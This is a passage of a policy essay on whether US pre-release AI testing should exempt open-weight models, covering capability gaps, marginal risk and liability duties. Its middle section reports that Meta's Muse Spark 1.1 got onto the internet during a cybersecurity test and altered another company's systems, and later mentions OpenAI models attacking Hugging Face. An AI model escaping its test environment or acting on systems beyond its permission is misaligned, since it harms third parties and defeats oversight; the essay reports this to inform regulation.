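The administration also considered discouraging Americans from using Chinese models. In July, officials were discussing procurement limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relayed reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and anyone could still download the model, although the article suggests that a listing would cut off American access to a lab's technology.

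Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the US government had imposed no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and had made no new listings over the alleged copying of American models. Zhou describes a narrower policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

Congress may push for more. In a joint report published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

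### The reasons for the exemption

The White House has published neither the exemption nor a reason for it. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the framework as an attempt to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China.

Companies that benefit from open models had been making the same case. In late July, Nvidia and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would weaken competition and push more users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

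OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign the open-weights letter. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta may be an exception, since Chow lists it as a signatory and it had offered its closed Muse Spark 1.1 through an API since July 9. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it publishes open-weight models and sells chips to the companies that run them.

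The letter responded mainly to proposals to restrict Chinese models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association helped produce the exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaigners that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this is no reason to exempt them from a safety review.

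Testing could still put American developers at a disadvantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. An American model of the same quality that waited another 30 days would be 94 days behind, and its Chinese rivals wouldn't have to wait. The disadvantage would be smaller if the government ran its tests while the developer was still finishing its own. Chinese companies already accept some delay, since Z.ai and Moonshot have both waited about two weeks between launching a model and publishing its weights.

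Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open-weight models don't yet match the best American closed models, which is another possible reason for the exemption. But if the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, a weaker open model would be outside it anyway. The exemption would then make a difference only when an American open-weight model reaches the frontier, and the government would have most reason to test that model.

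The exemption also departs from earlier federal advice. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open weights, because there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions. It also advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. President Biden had commissioned the advice in an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Testing open models before release would be a good way to monitor those risks, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's right to publish.

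### The case for testing open models, and the replies

Nobody can recall published weights, so a government with time to test only some models would have good reason to start with the ones developers plan to publish.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, about four weeks after putting the model on sale. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which would have taken that version out of the testing programme. MacCarthy argues that a decision to publish weights can't be a reason for less testing, and the example supports this well.

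A common objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that people can remove them in minutes. The government should therefore test what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The order's benchmark seems suited to this because it measures hacking ability, not how often a model refuses. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs. This is only partly convincing, since the host can close the accounts of customers who try.

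The replies about competition are stronger. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that if American companies stop publishing open models, people elsewhere will use Chinese ones, which may be more dangerous. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The government could also favour these models in its own purchasing.

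But Hedlin's argument does not support leaving open models untested. Hedlin is arguing against a ban and expects open models to need different safety rules, and the proposed payments would require safety tests.

MacCarthy and Hedlin both base arguments on negotiations with China. Hedlin says a US proposal for joint rules on open models would look like a pretext for holding back Chinese companies if the United States had no open models capable enough to be subject to them. MacCarthy thinks the exemption gives away leverage, and wants every model to pass a safety review before it can be sold in the United States. An American proposal to test frontier open models would also be easier to take seriously if the United States tested its own.

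Finally, a voluntary test doesn't guarantee a safe release, because a developer could receive a worrying result and publish the weights anyway. MacCarthy accepts that a review would need the power to ban models that fail. The current order gives no such power, so extending it to open models would mainly give the government and its partners advance warning. A few weeks' notice could still help software makers fix the flaws the model can find.

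### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models also cost much less to run, and that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

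A rule that covers only the state of the art could miss American open-weight models indefinitely. Anthropic decided in April that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release. In September it reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Closed models had improved by then, so an American open-weight model with the same ability might not count as state of the art, even though it could do what had worried Anthropic in April.

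A fixed capability threshold would cover any American open-weight model that reached it, even one that trailed the leading models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are, and the same reasoning applies to American models. The order allows such a threshold, but the NSA hasn't disclosed whether it uses one.

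The best argument for a relative standard is that defenders can use the newest closed models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. The danger from a given level of hacking ability would then fall over time. This argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because the gap between closed and open models has shrunk, and many organisations take months to install fixes.

The House committees concluded that the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their example shows a lead of about five months, which is within AISI's range. This is stronger evidence that a lead of a few months provides little safety than that the lead has disappeared.

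There is also evidence that attackers use open models. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones, had risen markedly since September. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

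Neither British source settles whether the exemption is a mistake. AISI's estimate rests on tests of Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, while the exemption benefits American models, which are further behind on general benchmarks. The estimate concerns hacking, so it can't show how large the gap is in biology. It also doesn't show how much damage a model would do in practice.

The National Cyber Security Centre's report shows that attackers find open models useful, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. Some of the attackers used hosted models. A programme that tests American frontier models before release would have done little about cheap models that were already released, or about the Chinese one that the attacker reportedly used in South Korea. The evidence therefore shows that open models are capable enough to matter, but not how much harm testing would prevent.

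### Three alternatives

Several proposals would replace the exemption with some other way of managing open releases.

| Proposal | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection in exchange for tested open releases | Before publication | Companies that don't want the protection can ignore it |
| Controls on download sites and cloud companies | After publication | It misses private copies and foreign hosts |
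| Licences to publish, with free-speech protections | Before publication | It would probably need a new law, and courts might reject it |

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The companies want the safe harbour so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models.

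This would link openness to testing, whereas the present exemption lets a developer avoid testing by being open. It would also give American businesses a steadier supply of open models. But the safe harbour protects companies from antitrust claims, not from liability for harm that a published model causes. It would have little effect on a company that already publishes its weights and doesn't need to cooperate with its rivals. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model on time.

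Controls on companies that host models could cover Chinese models as well as American ones. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy identifies two kinds of company that US law can reach: download sites such as Hugging Face, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the government banned a dangerous model, these companies would have to stop offering it.

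Critics reply that copies of published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if governments banned guns, only outlaws would have them, and points out that gun bans have still made people safer. The comparison is imperfect because files are much easier to copy than guns, but a ban would still make a model less convenient for most people to get and run.

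How well cloud controls work depends on the model's size. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro without renting hardware, but GLM-5.3 is about a tenth of its size, with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A criminal group could buy such a server and avoid cloud controls.

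Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing a dangerous model's weights might conflict with the First Amendment. Because the amendment protects freedom of speech, US courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

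Some American courts have treated computer source code as protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That argument is harder to make for model weights, since an automated process produces them and nobody can read them as text. Researchers do publish and study weights, however, which gives some support to treating them as speech.

The protections might resemble those in American law on film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of showing that the film is unprotected, and that a court must promptly make the final decision. If the same rules applied to weights, the government would have to explain within a short, fixed time why a model is too dangerous to publish, and a judge could overrule the government.

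The current programme would be a poor basis for such a system because a developer can't easily challenge a decision in court if the benchmark is classified and the framework is secret. The government could keep the most dangerous test questions secret but publish the threshold and the reasons for each decision. This would also help open-weight developers under the voluntary programme, who could then tell in advance when a model was likely to need testing.

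## Is a duty that open release cannot meet a faulty duty or a reason not to release?

Developers of open-weight models can let others test a model before release as easily as other developers can. The harder dispute is over what the law may require of them after release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty to recall a dangerous model either doesn't fit open releases or amounts to a ban on them.

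Advocates of open models would rewrite duties that open release cannot meet, while critics would keep the weights private. Other researchers would first ask how much harm people could do with the model that they couldn't do already.

### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that a legal duty should reflect what the person under it actually knows and controls. The main example, from outside AI, is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires the provider of an operating system to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. This suits iOS and Windows, where one company runs the accounts, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers help maintain, have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

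Legislators responded with a follow-up bill that excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence allowing recipients to copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater says this preserves the law's purpose, because companies that have the accounts must still send the signal.

AI safety is a harder case than operating systems. Most people use an operating system from a large company, so exempting Linux leaves most of the protection in place. But if one open-weight model can help someone build a weapon, strict duties on every other model don't make up for it. The Linux exemption also depends on the licence, not on whether the developer keeps control. A company that distributed an open operating system and ran user accounts for it would apparently be exempt, though it could collect ages as easily as Apple.

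AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies a similar argument to AI models. Many proposed laws require reasonable care, and the customs that define it come mostly from companies that host their models. An open developer could therefore look careless for omitting account checks and filters it cannot run. The essay argues that governments should be able to restrict a model only if they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk and cannot reduce it in a less burdensome way. It accepts that they could require outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

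The open letter of July 2026 makes a broader case. OpenAI and Google signed within days of the first 25 signatories, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find weaknesses in a model they can examine. They argue against prohibition and don't discuss monitoring, incident reports or recall.

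Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but not with its optimism about defence. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The principle of knowledge and control is a good reason not to require the impossible of developers after release. It also supports imposing demanding duties before release, when the developer knows more about the model than anyone else and controls every copy. A developer that has released a model can't fairly use its lack of control as an excuse for not running tests it could have run before release.

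### Openness as a choice

Harris (2023), a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, set out in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* to find rules that open models in particular would need, but concluded that nearly all the sensible ones should cover every developer. Harris concedes that developers who host their models can comply much more easily, but doesn't consider this a reason to exempt open releases. The developer chooses to publish and may profit from it, while the public bears the risk. Harris calls this "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society".

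*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) makes a legal version of the argument. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, writes that difficulty is no defence for breaking the law. If a company publishes a model that has memorised a Harry Potter book, it can't escape copyright law just because it can't correct copies people have already downloaded. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that people who give something away still have to take reasonable care, and compares special treatment for open models with charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits.

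Atkinson's point is a good answer to a company that has broken an existing law, but it doesn't settle what law a legislature should write. Legislators still have to justify a duty that nobody who publishes weights can perform.

The critics' own proposals are also very strict. Harris wanted to pause all new open releases until removing a model's safeguards cost nearly as much as training a similar model. No known method comes close to meeting that standard. Harris also suggested treating any model with more than 10 billion parameters as higher-risk, a threshold that many models far behind the frontier now exceed. Harris would allow a release if the developer could show that nobody could repurpose the model for harm, but few general-purpose models, hosted or not, could pass that test.

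Atkinson would exempt non-profit research groups from some rules if they release their work for non-commercial use and only to verified researchers. Other groups would have to ask a democratic body for an exemption. A model released only to verified researchers isn't open-weight in the ordinary sense, because most people can't download it.

Despite these objections, the developer chooses to publish, and it knows beforehand which powers it will lose. If a model is acceptably safe only while someone can monitor it and switch it off, that is a reason not to publish it, whatever the statute requires. But most open-weight models aren't that dangerous, so the argument has little bearing on them.

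### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. Several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. They tried the steps on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake nude images of real people |
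|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| 3. Examine existing defences | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Social networks can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
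| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Clear: open models let unskilled people make images of a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
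| **Added risk in 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

The test separates dangers that people often group together. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that writing malware needs a separate analysis from finding flaws.

Their low estimate of the marginal risk for software flaws is now out of date, given GLM-5.3's test results and the reported use of a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. The sixth step allowed for this, because the estimate assumed that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Estimates of marginal risk therefore need regular revision, but a developer can't take back weights it has already published.

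Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete risk analyses. They said the gaps left those studies insufficient to show that open models had added risk, but didn't make them wrong. Whether that insufficiency favors release depends on who has the burden of proof. AI Frontiers calls for confident evidence of harm before a government restricts a model, while Harris wants evidence of safety before a developer publishes one. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when a regulator can act on it later, but much riskier with open weights, because people may have copied them before the evidence arrives.

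Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the six steps as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. The steps don't include weighing benefits against risks, and they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over the best open model already available. Each new model becomes the baseline for the next. After 15 releases at the limit, the risk has more than doubled (1.05^15 is about 2.1), even though every release complied with the rule. If the regulator had capped the risk at 20% above its original level, the fourth release would have exceeded the cap.

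The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring any increase. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines, sometimes comparing a new model with a world without modern AI and sometimes with the most dangerous models already available.

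Comparing each release with existing technology lets the accepted level of risk drift upward only if the rule allows each release a small increase. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

Researchers draw different lessons from the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights. Wallace and colleagues put more emphasis on added harm for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after release. For the same reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns developers against basing an open release on a comparison with their previous one. The two positions are compatible if a model must also stay below a fixed danger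 threshold, as OpenAI required of gpt-oss. The problem arises when a developer uses the comparison to justify releasing a model that exceeds the threshold.

Closed companies have used this excuse too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found clauses about marginal risk in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. When US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models in June 2026, the company objected that other models offered the same capability, according to The Next Web.

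This reasoning can weaken safety across the industry. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one company relaxing its precautions could lead many others to do so at once. It also says that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company increases them.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that "everyone else is doing it" rarely excuses putting lives at risk, and that the marginal-risk test discourages developers from agreeing on limits. The usual reply is that one developer's restraint protects nobody if an equally dangerous model is already public. That is a fair reply from a single company, or from a country deciding about its own developers while foreign models circulate. But anybody able to set rules for all developers could have stopped the earlier releases too, so it is a poor reply from them.

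### Hammers, software and products nobody can recall

Both sides rely on comparisons with familiar products. A hammer maker isn't responsible for an assault with one of its hammers, and Howard said much the same about word processors. The comparison is fair for most models, but it fails if a model supplies a skill the attacker lacks, because a hammer doesn't give its user new skills and can't hurt thousands of people at once.

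Open-source software is a closer match. Its developers can't force users to install a patch, and the law often makes allowances for this. Slater points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter rules for some organisations that support it. But a business installs a security patch to protect itself, while an attacker has no reason to replace a dangerous model with a safer one. Programmers can also read software and correct a faulty line, which they can't do with billions of weights. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) likewise doubt that open weights will bring all the accountability their advocates promise.

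The AI Frontiers essay favours a comparison with fire, which people shared while they wrote fire codes and built fire engines. But they had centuries to do this, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. The essay also mentions fertiliser sellers, who help keep bomb ingredients from dangerous people. These sellers can refuse a suspicious customer, so they are more like someone who hosts a model than someone who publishes its weights.

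Atkinson compares developers who say their model adds no new risk to a chemical company that excuses its pollution because others have already polluted the water. The comparison works if the new model is more capable or easier to use than existing ones, but not if it is equivalent to them. More waste always makes the water dirtier, while another model of the same ability may add almost no risk.

The most useful comparison for an open-weight model is a product that nobody can recall, such as a vaccine that a doctor has already injected. Regulators allow vaccines but still require trials before use and reports of side effects afterwards. Patients can't copy or alter a dose, however, so a bad vaccine does less lasting damage than a dangerous model might.

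Living organisms, like model weights, can spread beyond recall once released. Australia has never got rid of the cane toads that scientists released there in 1935. EU law addresses this risk by requiring approval before anyone releases a genetically modified organism into the environment. The comparison with weights is imperfect because toads breed without help, while a model does nothing until someone runs it.

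### Impossible duties and costly ones

Open developers sometimes object to expensive duties as though they were impossible. The difference matters because a legislature can reduce the cost of a duty, but no amount of time or money would let developers meet an impossible one.

| Duty | Can a developer that publishes weights perform it? |
|---|---|
| Recall or patch every copy, monitor private use, or cut off a user | No, whatever its size or budget |
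| Keep safeguards working against someone who retrains a dangerous model | Not with any method that researchers have demonstrated, though this could change |
| Revoke a licence | Only if it chose a licence that allows this |
| Test the worst modified version, pay outside evaluators, write documentation, or search for public signs of misuse | Yes, at a cost |

Costly duties can still do harm. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an attack on SB 1047, argued that vague requirements would shut out open-source contributors who have no revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors. This is a good argument for clear rules, shared evaluators and thresholds that exclude small projects, but a weak one for exempting a company that can afford to train a frontier model. AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions on open models, calls outside evaluation and documentation "relatively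 straightforward".

A duty that open release cannot meet works as a ban on open release, so a legislature should impose it only on models whose release it would be willing to forbid. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to recall its model. If a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, the law blocks a useful release for no benefit, and the duty is faulty. If a model would let a novice make a dangerous virus, no precaution after release would make up for that, so the developer's inability to recall it is a good reason not to release it.

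Even for the second model, a recall duty is a clumsy way to legislate. A legislature could forbid publication directly, state the level of danger that triggers the ban, and let developers challenge the decision. The final version of SB 1047 came closer to this than the first version did, because it separated the shutdown duty from the rule against unreasonably risky releases.

### Whether the rules favour closed companies

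Many safety duties are easier for hosts, but this alone doesn't make them unfair. Rules on food hygiene are easier for clean restaurants. The charge of unfair advantage would hold if all of these were true:

- Open developers find the duty harder for some reason other than the greater danger of their releases.
- A duty that open developers could meet would protect the public equally well.
- The rule changes what developers publish or which models customers choose.
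- Hosts don't bear comparable burdens of their own.

The first two are probably true of a recall duty that covers weak models. They are doubtful for a duty to monitor the most capable models, because OpenAI learned things from its logs about its models' attack on Hugging Face that no test before release had shown. Whether the fourth is true varies by country. In the United States, the June export controls and, reportedly, the government's testing programme have both applied to hosted models.

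Companies' motives for supporting or opposing a duty don't settle whether it is faulty. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing and export controls on frontier models. Amodei denies trying to shield Anthropic's closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter's supporters include OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, so not all closed companies want to restrict open ones. But signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that many other signatories profit from open models. A rule could also favour closed companies even if nobody intended it to.

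There is little evidence that such rules have changed releases, and much of it consists of predictions about SB 1047. In August 2024, New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* warned that the bill could discourage developers from sharing models and lead to a more closed market. The magazine Reason published a similar warning. Newsom vetoed the bill, so these predictions could not be tested.

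The best-known delays were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks for the same reason. AI Frontiers notes that Meta delayed its largest Llama model, Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason it might keep its most capable future models closed. Fear of regulation may have influenced these companies, but so may commercial interests, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host.

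Meta, Moonshot and Amazon have also published the weights of large models since the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. These releases show that the rules haven't stopped frontier developers from publishing weights, but the rules may still have prevented some releases. A company that drops a planned release has little reason to explain why, and a startup that never trains a model leaves no record of what it might have published.

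Better evidence would come from a developer that published a model in one place, withheld it in another, and blamed a duty it couldn't perform. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. But its complaint was about the use of Europeans' data for training, not about monitoring or recall duties.
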